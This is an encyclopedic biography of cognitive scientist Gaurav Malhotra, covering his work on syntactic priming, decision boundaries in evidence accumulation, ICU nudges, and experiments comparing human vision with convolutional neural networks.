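# Gaurav Malhotra: career and research on human decision-making and vision

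## Education, research posts and present work

Gaurav Malhotra is a cognitive scientist who studies how people make decisions and recognise objects, and whether artificial neural networks do these things in the same way. In 2024 he moved from the University of Bristol, in England, to the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York, as an assistant professor of psychology. He was hired under the university's artificial intelligence cluster hire, a plan to recruit 27 academics in fields from public health to political science. A $5.2 million share of a state-wide hiring fund made the plan possible, according to the University at Albany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*. Malhotra directs the university's Computational Cognition Lab. He studies both decision-making and vision by combining computational models with experiments on people, according to the University at Albany's *Gaurav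 Malhotra* profile.

### From software to psychology

According to his curriculum vitae (Malhotra, 2023), Gaurav Malhotra studied for a degree in computer science at Thapar University in India (1996 to 2000). He then spent two years as a software engineer at Hughes Software, working on systems that connected older analogue telephone networks to internet telephony. He next took an MSc in informatics (2002 to 2003) and a PhD in psychology (2004 to 2009) at the University of Edinburgh.

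Malhotra's doctoral thesis, "Dynamics of syntactic priming", dealt with speakers' tendency to reuse sentence structures they have just met, usually without noticing. Someone who has just heard "A dog brought a bone to a girl" becomes more likely to say "The woman gave the book to the man" than "The woman gave the man the book". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this effect can last through ten intervening sentences. Repeating the verb strengthens it, but this "lexical boost" fades fast.

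Malhotra wanted to know why syntactic choices change over time in this way, and what the changes reveal about the mechanism of speaking. The abstract of his thesis, *Dynamics of structural priming*, in Edinburgh's repository describes mathematical models that treat the speaker's mind as a dynamical system, one whose present state and latest input determine its next state. In simulations, the basic effect decayed gradually and the lexical boost dropped sharply, as in experiments. Malhotra, Pickering and colleagues published an early part of the work in 2008 as *On the Persistence of Structural Priming*. The rival theory treats priming as a by-product of learning, in which listeners predict what they will hear, get it wrong and adjust. Malhotra's models instead explained the effect through attention, working memory and long-term memory. The encyclopedia's entry favours learning as the explanation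 for the basic effect and short-lived memory for the boost, so the later evidence it reviews supports Malhotra's thesis better on the boost than on the basic effect.

From 2009 to 2011 Malhotra was a postdoctoral researcher at Aix-Marseille University in France, working on a model of how people come to expect an event at a particular time.

### Two grants at Bristol

Malhotra came to Bristol in 2012 as a senior research associate on a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. The £1.6 million grant ran from October 2011 to February 2016 and paid for a centre to study decisions made under changing conditions, with poor information and little time, according to the University of Bristol's *Making decisions in an unstable world*. The psychologist Iain Gilchrist and the mathematician David Leslie directed the centre. In the University of Bristol's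 *£1.6million for research into decision making*, Leslie said the plan was to combine mathematical theories of the best possible decision with experiments on how people actually decide. Malhotra's work combined the two, and Leslie co-authored his main papers on the subject.

He held the post until 2018, and smaller grants funded work in other areas. He worked with consultants at the Bristol Royal Infirmary on "nudges" that might improve doctors' decisions in intensive care, and with engineers on removing noise from images and video. He also helped calculate the best gut size for a small bird, which has to balance the energy it gains from food against the demands of foraging and digestion.

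Malhotra's research on decisions centres on the theory of evidence accumulation. For example, when a person judges whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right, any single glimpse may mislead. According to the theory, the person keeps a running total in which each glimpse counts towards one answer or the other, and chooses when the total reaches a certain level, called the decision boundary. Raising the boundary makes choices slower but more accurate, and the best level depends on the stakes. If each correct answer earns a reward and time is short, it makes sense to maximise the reward rate, which is the average reward per unit of time over many decisions. On a hard problem, waiting longer can lower that rate more than an error would. Researchers fit such models to choices and response times to separate a person's effort from their strategy, as in *The dynamics of competition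 and decision-making*, a study of people playing timed contests against a computer. Malhotra himself asked whether the boundary should fall as a decision goes on, and whether people lower it.

In 2018 he became a research fellow on "Generalization in Mind and Machine", a European Research Council (ERC) grant that ran from September 2017 to August 2022. The principal investigator was Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol. Malhotra's CV describes the grant only as a large one for testing whether AI models capture human cognition, and lists him as its co-lead. His papers appear among the grant's results in both the University of Bristol's project record and its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

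The project addressed an old dispute about whether the mind uses symbols, internal units that keep their identity as they enter new combinations. Defenders of symbols argue that people need them to generalise beyond their experience. Most neural networks have no built-in symbols. If one of these networks could generalise as widely as people do, that would remove a main reason for believing in mental symbols. The project therefore compared people with networks in vision, memory and reasoning. Its objective, as listed in CORDIS, also included new learning algorithms to make symbolic systems biologically plausible, which the applicants rated as the riskiest part.

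Bowers had already taken a side in this dispute, arguing that the brain codes each familiar word with its own unit rather than a pattern spread over many units, according to the University of Bristol's *My Research Team* page. Marin Dujmović, the other regular collaborator, came from the University of Zadar in Croatia, where he had studied human reasoning, and was a research student on the project from 2018 to 2023. The three seem to have begun working together in 2018, when Malhotra's fellowship and Dujmović's studies both started. Their first joint paper in the CV dates from 2020. The group's best-known statement is "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision", a 13-author article that calls for controlled experiments when comparing networks with people.

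Many of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers for the brightness or colour of each pixel. Its first layer contains filters, which are patches of weights a few pixels wide. The program slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixel values by the weights at every position and adds up the products. This produces a map of where the image resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps and so responds to combinations of edges. After many layers, the network produces a score for each category, such as "dog" or "aeroplane". The weights start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the errors on labelled images. Nothing in this procedure favours shape over texture or a stray patch of colour if each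 predicts the label. A CNN can therefore name objects correctly while relying on something that people ignore. Malhotra's vision experiments gave people and CNNs the same images to find out how often that happens.

### The Albany laboratory

A paper with Malhotra's Albany address carried on the Bristol programme and acknowledged the ERC grant. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, studied networks that compress an image into a short code and then redraw the image from it. Researchers had hoped that disentangled representations, codes in which separate units stand for separate properties such as colour and position, would let a network redraw familiar properties in new combinations. Earlier tests had disappointed them. The 2024 paper tried networks that first divide the image into objects. When training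 left out half the colours of a pill-shaped object, the new type of network redrew the missing combinations with an error of about 10, against 180 for a standard one. (Below 20, the copy and the original look much the same.)

The network did worse with a heart at unfamiliar angles. The authors suspected that a rotated heart contains small details, such as the dip at the top, that never appeared at that angle in the training images. They built a new set of images from the twelve pominoes known as pentominoes, shapes made of five square blocks, in which every detail is a straight line or a right angle. A simplified network could redraw even pentominoes that were absent from its training, and its performance fell clearly only when the authors held back six of the twelve. They trained only one network per test, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact margins.

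Malhotra described newer projects in the interview *Q&A With Gaurav Malhotra* (Frick, 2026). One, with an undergraduate, uses "Franken-objects", which are invented objects that nobody has seen before. Some have an assigned use, such as cutting or smashing. Participants learn the objects and their uses, then see distorted versions and report whether each looks familiar and what it can do. Some distortions alter a part that matters to the object's use, and others don't affect its use. If distortions that affect use disrupt recognition more than equally large ones that don't, then an object's use has shaped how people remember its form. The study was still in progress in March 2026.

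Another of Malhotra's projects concerns mental effort. People often make suboptimal decisions, and he asks why they evolved to do so. He hypothesizes that people manage an energy budget and shift to strategies that save effort as problems grow more demanding, partly because time spent on one problem leaves less for the next. Some control process would then have to determine how much effort a problem deserves and when to give up on it. He suggests that the same process might help explain why people with depression get stuck in harmful thoughts.

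Others have put similar ideas into mathematics. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes the value of one more step of thought as

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa$$

Here V(s_t) is the expected benefit of stopping now with the best answer available, and κ is the penalty for another step. Thinking should continue while the whole expression is positive. Bénon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The online metacognitive control of decisions*, built a model on the same balance, with a person's confidence in the decision as the benefit. A choice that looks hasty by reward rate alone may be reasonable once effort is counted. But an unmeasured penalty for effort can be used to explain almost any behaviour, so the hypothesis needs a measure of effort that does not come from the decisions it is supposed to explain. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026),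 in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, found that participants adjusted their stopping rules to predictable changes in a task, at least partially, in ways that raised their reward rate. An energy budget would produce partial adjustment, but so would other limits on the mind.

Malhotra also hopes that knowing how people form mental shortcuts will help build AI systems that work more like human cognition, and that this would give people more control over these systems and better guardrails.

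### Effort in people and in reasoning models

Malhotra is working with students of psychology and information science to investigate why both people and large language models take longer over certain reasoning problems. He is struck by how models' written reasoning can digress, even on two plus two, into whether the question is a trick. In the interview with Frick, he also says that developers build AI systems to get tasks done, not to do them as efficiently as possible.

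By 2026 that was no longer true in general. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, already vary how much they write. OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model depending on its complexity, and several companies sell the amount of reasoning as an adjustable setting, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Reasoning models also write more on harder problems. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with human response times on seven kinds of task. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of one kind and reached 0.97 across the kinds, according to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reported a similar parallel for dilemmas in content moderation,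 and Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, reported one for finding the most likely explanation of a set of facts.

Malhotra's collaborators have disputed what the parallel means. Dujmović objected in 2026 that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, as a bird and a car might. Ivan Vankov, Bowers and others reported that raising the effort setting of an open OpenAI model hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it too wrote at length about 2 + 2. They suspected that training had made it wordy. Hu and Wang then ran that model and a smaller one at three effort settings. The setting barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic, and they concluded that it acts as an upper limit, while training determines how the models distribute effort among problems. They also found longer reasoning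 on the harder type of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons, which wordiness alone does not explain.

Malhotra's remark holds up better on knowing when to stop. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems. On visual puzzles that involve working out a rule from coloured grids, people's failed attempts were shorter on average than their successful ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer. Problems in everyday intuition gave a similar pattern, but on problems about relations between things, analysed separately, people and models both took longer when they succeeded. The data contain only one attempt per model on each problem, so they cannot show how a single model's stopping varies between attempts.

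An experiment by Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, is closer to Malhotra's own subject. Players pressed four buttons that lit up red or green, and had to identify the one biased towards red. People succeeded in about 61% of games, about the same as the best model. Longer reasoning made the models much better at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had, but only slightly better at choosing which button to press next. The top quarter of human players chose buttons better than any model. The game fixed the number of presses, so neither people nor models had to decide when they had seen enough.

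## How long to gather evidence before deciding: theory and experiments

### Wald's test and the constant boundary

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for choosing between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. For example, in a game where a reward lies on an upper or a lower path, arrows appear one at a time, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the reward. After each arrow, a player following Wald's rule calculates the likelihood ratio, the probability of the arrows so far if the reward is up divided by their probability if it is down. The player chooses up if the ratio reaches a set upper value, down if it reaches a set lower value, and otherwise waits for another arrow. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure achieves the same accuracy with fewer observations on average.

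Each up arrow multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, and each down arrow divides it by the same number. After n_u up arrows and n_d down arrows it is therefore

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{n_u-n_d}$$

Only the lead of one direction over the other matters. A lead of three is equally good evidence after three arrows and after 103, so a player who would stop at a lead of three early on has no reason to require a larger or smaller one later. The decision boundary should therefore stay constant. In 2006 Rafal Bogacz and others showed that a constant boundary of the right height also maximises the reward rate if all decisions are equally hard.

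That proviso often fails outside the laboratory. A player who doesn't know how reliable the arrows are can infer from a long wait without a clear lead that they are probably unreliable. The psychologists Dorwin Cartwright and Leon Festinger suspected in 1943 that people's restraint weakens the longer they hesitate. In *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2014) cite a 2012 calculation by Jan Drugowitsch and others in which a falling boundary earned the most when easy and hard trials were mixed. But that calculation also subtracted a penalty for every observation, and other models imposed a deadline, so it was unclear which of these conditions were necessary for a falling boundary to be best.

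### A model with neither deadlines nor charges

Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, removed both the deadline and the charge. Their decision-maker's state is (t, x), where t is the number of cues seen so far and x is the number of "up" cues minus the number of "down" cues. After up, up, down, up, the state is (4, 2). The decision-maker can then "wait" and see another cue, which leads to (5, 3) or (5, 1), or "go", which means choosing the direction in the lead, collecting a reward if it is correct, and starting the next trial at (0, 0) after a delay. A policy assigns one of these two actions to every state, and the decision boundary separates the "wait" states from the "go" states.

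The decision-maker knows what kinds of trial exist but not which kind this one is. Let u be the probability that a cue points up. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible u from the cues so far:

$$P(u \mid t,x)=\frac{u^{(t+x)/2}\,(1-u)^{(t-x)/2}\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'} u'^{(t+x)/2}\,(1-u')^{(t-x)/2}\,P(u')}$$

The exponents are the numbers of up and down cues. These probabilities determine the two quantities the decision-maker needs: p, the chance that the next cue will point up, and c, the chance that a choice made now would be correct.

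A standard algorithm called policy iteration then finds the best policy. It starts from an arbitrary one (here, "go" in every state) and calculates the average reward per time step, ρ, that this policy would earn. It also calculates a relative value v for each state, meaning how much better or worse off the decision-maker is there than at the start of a trial. Next it revises the policy, choosing "wait" wherever

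$$p\,v_{(t+1,x+1)}+(1-p)\,v_{(t+1,x-1)} > c\,(R_C-D_C\rho)+(1-c)(R_I-D_I\rho)$$

R_C and R_I are the rewards for correct and incorrect choices, and D_C and D_I are the delays that follow them. Multiplying a delay by ρ gives the reward the decision-maker could have earned in that time. The algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing, at which point no other policy has a higher reward rate.

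A small example shows why time matters. Suppose that cues are right 70% of the time on half the trials and 50% of the time on the rest, so that the second kind is impossible. Up and down are equally likely to be correct. The decision-maker has a lead of two "up" cues, either after two cues (both up) or after ten (six up, four down). Multiplying the starting probability of each case by the probability of the cues gives these weights:

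| Cues seen | Reward up, 70% cues | Reward down, 70% cues | Impossible trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ¼ × 0.7² = 0.1225 | ¼ × 0.3² = 0.0225 | ½ × 0.5² = 0.1250 | 0.2700 |
| 10 | ¼ × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁴ = 0.000238 | ¼ × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴ = 0.000044 | ½ × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.000488 | 0.000770 |

The chance that the trial is impossible rises from 0.1250/0.2700, or about 46%, after two cues to 0.000488/0.000770, or about 63%, after ten. Choosing "up" is correct in half of the impossible trials and in the other trials whose answer is "up". With the same lead, the chance of being right therefore falls from (0.1225 + 0.0625)/0.2700, or about 69%, after two cues to (0.000238 + 0.000244)/0.000770, or about 63%, after ten.

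If every trial had 70% cues, the chance of being right after two cues pointing the same way would be 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), about 84%. It would be the same after ten cues split six to four, because the four extra pairs of opposite cues multiply every term by (0.7 × 0.3)⁴, which cancels. In the mixed game, each such pair multiplies the weight of the 70% trials by 0.21 and the weight of the impossible trials by 0.25, so the factors don't cancel and an impossible trial becomes more likely.

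Malhotra and colleagues computed the best boundaries for this mixture, with a delay after each choice equal to 150 cues. The decision-maker should always wait for a lead of five if all cues are 70% reliable, and should guess at once if all cues are worthless. In the mixture, the boundary starts at a lead of four and falls to zero by the 44th cue, when a player whose totals are level should be about 98% sure that the trial is impossible. The team proved that the boundary must eventually reach zero whenever some of the trials are impossible.

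The fall in the boundary shrinks and soon disappears as the hard trials get a little easier. The boundary still drops when hard cues are right 52% or 55% of the time, but at 60% it stays at five for at least the first 50 cues. When the easy cues are right 95% of the time and the hard ones 60%, the best boundary rises from four to six. In every case the boundary starts between the levels that would suit each kind of trial alone, and may then move towards the level for hard trials as it becomes more likely that the trial is hard. It makes sense to decide quickly on very hard trials, where waiting gains little, but to wait longer on moderately hard trials than on easy ones, because it takes more cues to reach a sound answer.

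The delay after an error affects the best boundary, but the delay after a correct choice does not, as long as it is no longer than the other. Some algebra explains this. If a policy is correct with probability P and takes an average time T to decide, and each correct choice earns one unit, its reward rate is P divided by T + P·D_C + (1 − P)·D_I. Turned upside down, this becomes

$$\frac{T+D_I}{P}-(D_I-D_C)$$

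The best policy minimizes this expression. D_C appears only in the second term, which is the same for every policy, so changing D_C cannot change which policy is best. The experiments later used this fact.

The theory also covers prior knowledge and the option to skip a trial. If the reward is up on 70% of trials and all cues are 70% reliable, the best boundaries shift from five each way to four for "up" and six for "down", so the prior knowledge has the same effect as one cue. When impossible trials are mixed in, the influence of prior knowledge grows during a trial, because a long trial suggests that the cues are less reliable. If the decision-maker can skip a trial in exchange for a shorter delay, skipping helps only when difficulties are mixed and a long wait has produced little or no lead. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had seen something similar in monkeys in 2009. The animals could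 choose a small but certain reward, and they took it when they were unlikely to judge the motion of the dots correctly.

### Six experiments on people

The same team tested the theory in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017). In the first of six experiments, 24 people guided a Pacman along a path that kept forking. At each fork an arrow flashed every 200 milliseconds, and players could watch as many as they liked before jumping up or down. A picture of an elephant or a penguin showed whether the arrows were 70% reliable or uninformative. In mixed games a wall hid the animal, so players had to infer the arrows' reliability from the arrows alone. Each game lasted four or five minutes, regardless of how many choices the player made. Players earned about two cents for a correct choice, followed by a 3-second delay, and nothing for a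 wrong one, followed by a 10-second delay. The team excluded two players who did no better than chance in the mixed games.

In most experiments on rapid perception, researchers know what someone chose and how long it took, but not what evidence had reached the person by then. They have to infer the boundary by fitting whole models to response times. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to do this without assuming a shape for the boundary, but noted that nobody had proved that the method always finds a single solution when there are two options. The Pacman game avoids the problem because the computer stores every arrow. Each arrow supplies a data point: how many the player had seen (T), how large the lead was (X), and whether the player then waited or went. People don't respond identically to identical arrows, so the team fitted the probability of going with a logistic regression:

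$$\log\frac{P(\text{go})}{P(\text{wait})}=\beta_0+\beta_T T+\beta_X X$$

When going and waiting are equally likely, the left side of the equation is zero, which gives a straight line with slope −β_T/β_X. This line estimates the boundary. It is flat if only the lead matters and slopes down if players also become readier to go as time passes. Before estimating the line, the team discarded arrows that had appeared between the decision and the key press, usually just one. For mixed games, they used only the trials with 70% arrows, so that the cues were of the same quality as those in the easy games used for comparison.

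On average, the boundary fell 15.9 degrees more steeply in mixed games than in easy ones, as it should according to the theory. But it also fell by about 11.5 degrees in easy games, where it should have stayed flat. That slope lowers the required lead by about one arrow for every five seen. A model that included time fitted better than one with a constant boundary for 15 of the 22 players in mixed games and 13 in easy games.

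Changes over the session could hardly account for the difference between the games. If players kept their boundary constant within each trial but lowered it as the session went on, pooling the trials could make the boundary appear to fall within a trial. Players did watch slightly fewer arrows in the second half of the session (6.8 instead of 7.5 in easy games, 6.2 instead of 6.8 in mixed ones), but neither drop was statistically significant, and the drops were about the same size in both kinds of game.

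The next four experiments replaced the arrows with striped patches to the left or right of a cross. These cues were 72% reliable in easy games and gave no information in difficult ones. The experiments varied the speed of the cues and the delays, and each used a new group of 24 people.

| Experiment | Time between cues | Delay after correct / wrong choice | People analysed | Extra downward slope in mixed games |
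|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 3 s / 10 s | 22 | 15.9° |
| 2 | 200 ms | about 3 s / 10 s | 22 | 15.8° |
| 3 | 50 ms | about 0.8 s / 2.5 s | 24 | 11.8° |
| 4 | 200 ms | 10 s / 10 s | 18 | 18.0° |
| 5 | 50 ms | 2.5 s / 2.5 s | 22 | 7.2° (not significant) |
| 6 | 50 ms | 3.5 s / 3.5 s | 24 | −9.9° |

The third experiment addressed the possible objection that people count arrows deliberately and that fast perception works differently. With a cue every 50 milliseconds, people chose in well under half a second, and the difference remained, though it was less clear. Estimates are rougher at this speed because a small error in judging when someone stopped looking adds or removes several cues.

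The most informative experiment was the sixth, in which hard cues were right 60% of the time and easy ones 90%, a mixture for which the best boundary rises slightly. If people grow impatient whenever difficulties are mixed, their boundaries should have fallen as before. Instead, the boundary was roughly constant in mixed games and fell less steeply than in games with only hard cues. People did not raise the boundary in mixed games, but the difference between the two types of game was in the right direction. This result is also hard to reconcile with two other explanations of falling boundaries, that later cues count for more or that people set themselves a private deadline.

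Why, then, did people lower the boundary in games with a single difficulty? Malhotra and colleagues calculated the reward rate for every combination of starting height and slope. In the easy games of the second experiment, the best boundary was flat, at a lead of three. Reward dropped quickly if the boundary sloped up from there, but only gradually if it sloped down. Someone unsure of the best setting, or of how many cues they had seen, would lose less by erring downwards, and most players' boundaries lay in that region of small losses. (Malhotra's later idea of a mental energy budget could also explain the slope, but only if effort becomes more costly as a decision drags on.)

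The fourth and fifth experiments partly test this account. Equal delays leave the best boundary unchanged but reduce the loss from departing from it, so boundaries should be less tightly constrained. Boundaries varied more between people in the fourth experiment, and the team reports that the contrast between easy and mixed games became weaker with equal delays. However, the average contrast shrank only with fast cues, from 11.8 to 7.2 degrees. With slow cues it grew from 15.8 to 18.0, in an experiment that excluded a quarter of its participants because they did no better than chance. The calculated losses fit what people did, but the experiments don't establish that people chose their boundaries because of those losses.

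### Do people normally lower their boundaries?

Two large re-analyses had favoured constant boundaries. In 2015 Guy Hawkins and others examined eight studies and found that constant boundaries fitted the human data better overall. A year later Chelsea Voskuilen, Roger Ratcliff and Philip Smith reached the same conclusion for five of six experiments. Malhotra and colleagues replied that most of those studies asked people to be quick and accurate without paying them for it, so nobody can say which boundary would have been best. The exceptions were studies that rewarded monkeys for correct answers, and in those Hawkins and his colleagues did find evidence of falling boundaries.

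They also extended their model to many levels of difficulty and estimated the best boundaries for nine of the experiments. These boundaries were nearly flat, so even people who maximised their reward rate would have appeared to hold a constant boundary. The estimates are rough because the team had to guess the strength of the evidence from people's error rates.

This removes much of the conflict but not all of it. A flat boundary was best in the team's own easy games, but people lowered theirs anyway. If they did the same in ordinary perceptual tasks, the re-analyses should have found falling boundaries more often. The obvious remaining differences are that, in all six experiments, people were paid for results and could count the cues one by one.

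Other studies have not settled the matter either. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability*, a 2016 study that modelled choices from the exact dots each person had seen, called it unclear whether people lower their boundaries under time pressure. Two years later, *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* still described little or no support for falling boundaries in people. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (2022) showed that in choices among several options, a boundary that never changes can have a curved shape that looks like change over time. Kalburge and colleagues, however, did find partial adjustment of stopping rules in 2026. People can evidently change their boundary during a decision when they are rewarded for it, but it is much less certain that they do so in everyday perception, with no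 reward at stake.

### Intensive care and foraging birds

Malhotra also worked on decisions outside the laboratory. For patients on a ventilator, small breaths of about 6 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight improve outcomes. Most doctors say they use them, but many patients never get them, partly because staff must calculate the volume from the patient's height while making many other decisions. Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues, including Malhotra, tried two nudges in a Bristol intensive care unit (*Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU*, 2016). The first was to set new ventilators to the recommended volume by default. Breaths averaged 6.10 millilitres per kilogram for 125 patients on these machines and 6.47 for 182 on the older type. The second was a large wall display that turned red when breaths exceeded 8 millilitres per kilogram. Volumes took an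 estimated 4.2 hours to fall back below that level before the display was installed, 1.4 hours in its first year and 0.66 hours in its third. The display's effect is harder to judge because breath volumes were falling generally. The study did not measure survival. Kerlin, Small and colleagues applied the idea in a trial that introduces nudges in stages (*Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)*, 2021).

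The work on animals is closer to the boundary model, since it also calculates the best policy from an animal's state. In *Optimal gut size of small birds*, Ez-zizi, McNamara and colleagues (2018) described a bird by its stored fat and gut contents, and looked for the gut size that minimised its long-term risk of death. The best gut holds exactly one meal in rich environments, but a larger one, which lets the bird store undigested food, is better in harsh environments or when digestion is slower. In *Mechanistic models must link the field and the lab* (2019), Alasdair Houston and Malhotra criticised *How foraging works* (2019), a theory of why uncertainty about food makes animals seek it harder. They objected that the theory fixes the amount of food and its uncertainty and lets only the delays vary. Many laboratory experiments don't share those assumptions, which makes it hard to test the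 theory against them.

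## Experiments that give people and neural networks the same images

### An aeroplane, a horse and one pixel

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) tested whether a CNN would classify images by a single pixel. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and horses, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the category. Two standard CNNs trained on these images classified new images with the added pixels almost perfectly. But when an aeroplane image had the horse pixel, the networks tended to label it a horse. Without the pixel, accuracy was near chance for one network and somewhat higher for the other.

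Even a network that had first learned to classify the unaltered photographs with almost 90% accuracy could hardly classify them at all after further training on images with the pixel. When only 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy on images without it still fell to about 70%.

The researchers then tried a solution based on biology. Some cells in the early visual cortex respond to edges and bars of a particular width and orientation. The standard mathematical model of these cells is the Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades towards the edge. The team replaced a CNN's first layer with 64 Gabor filters and kept them fixed during training. Once a pair of light and dark stripes was four or five pixels wide, neither the single pixel nor scattered black and white dots affected accuracy much. A shift in brightness that depended on the category still affected it, and the network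 became less accurate overall as the stripes widened. The filters help by blurring out details finer than their stripes, which would not stop a network from classifying by a larger feature, such as a bright patch.

### Can people guess what a network will see?

The pixel study tested no people, on the reasonable assumption that nobody recognises a horse by one pixel. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested a similarly plausible assumption, that people cannot tell how a network will label adversarial images, which researchers design to make it go wrong. Some adversarial images are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a CNN confidently labels as, say, a bagel. Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess the network's label. With all 48 labels on offer, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.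 In a second group, which was asked only "What is this?", 90% did.

These percentages count people, not answers, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one image in 48, on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, the share of blindfolded participants who would "agree" with the network is

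$$P(\text{2 or more})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{exactly 1})\approx 0.264+0.186=0.45$$

The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on a majority. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one that plainly looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

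Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Ten percent is still five times chance, and Zhou and Firestone found that the network's label was among people's five most common answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. People evidently see something in these patterns that is related to the label. It could be the information the network uses, or only a hint such as colour.

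Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to find out. The first used ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. When the network's label appeared with three random ones, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of trials. Agreement fell to 28.5%, with chance at 25%, when the alternatives were things that might share the pattern's features. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which might also contain such a curve. The researchers picked these alternatives by eye, so the test was deliberately hard. But the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 labels and was still more than 99% confident.

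Agreement also varied with the pattern. Some patterns that the network labelled "penguin" suggested a penguin to people and others did not, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was close to chance for patterns that fooled a network trained on handwritten digits, and at chance for static-like images the team generated. Zhou and Firestone had found above-chance agreement on all eight of their own static-like images, but many of those contain a faint object near the centre. The team also chose 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten CNNs. On these, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network did so about 10% of the time.

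Other adversarial images are ordinary photographs with slight changes that people dismiss as noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat, with no time limit. The researchers had altered one version to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. They repeated this with other categories. When no pixel changed by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people picked the version altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the images did so on 85.3%. The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes. These changes therefore influence people, as Dujmović and colleagues had already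 allowed, but much less than they influence networks.

### Learning invented objects

People might miss such features only because they are too small or faint, so in *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) used features that anyone could see. Each image showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, grouped into one long bar and four short ones. Each of the five categories had a different arrangement of bars, which the authors call the shape.

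Every category also had a second diagnostic feature, a property that predicts the category. This was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place in the first task, the colour of one bar in the second, the average size of the patches in the third, and the colour of the whole figure in the fourth. Other details varied from image to image. In a pilot study, people could remember and point to the position of a single patch, so even the smallest feature was visible.

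Twenty-five people took part in each version of each task. They saw an image for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer. After every 60 training trials they took a test without feedback, on new images of four kinds. The pattern of scores reveals which feature a learner uses:

| Test images | Shape points to | Other feature points to | Score using shape | Score using other feature | Score using both |
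|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Category A | Category A | High | High | High |
| Conflict | Category A | Category B | High | Low | Medium |
| Shape | Category A | Nothing | High | Low | High |
| Non-shape | Nothing | Category A | Low | High | High |

In all four rows, "category A" is the answer that counts as correct.

The team compared people with an ideal learner, a statistical model that has no preference for any feature and makes use of everything it has seen. The model calculates the probability that an image x belongs to category c as

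$$P(c\mid x)\propto P(c)\prod_f \frac{N_c(x_f)+1}{\sum_v \left(N_c(v)+1\right)}$$

Here x_f is the value of feature f in the image, such as the third of the five shapes. N_c(x_f) is the number of training images in category c with this value, and the sum runs over all the values the feature can take. Adding one to each count gives values that have not yet appeared a probability above zero.

If the model has seen 60 images from each category, all with the category's own shape, a shape favours its category over any other by 61 to 1. If only 48 of the 60 images had the shape, the ratio would still be 49 to 1. A slightly less reliable feature is still strong evidence, so the ideal learner uses both.

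When shape and a non-shape feature both predicted the category perfectly, people classified by shape in the first three tasks. They scored 20% to 24% on the non-shape images, no better than guessing among five categories. The CNN, a standard network called ResNet50 already trained to classify photographs, did better on the non-shape images than on the shape images.

The researchers then changed the training trials so that shape predicted the category in only 80% of them, while the other feature predicted it in all of them. People still used shape in the same three tasks and scored 18% to 24% on the non-shape images. The CNN came to depend almost entirely on the other feature.

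The colour of the whole figure was the only feature that could compete with shape for people. When both were perfect predictors, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was the better predictor, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. The two conditions tested different people, and a difference of five between groups of this size could easily be chance. Hardly anyone learned both features, and nobody switched from one to the other during training.

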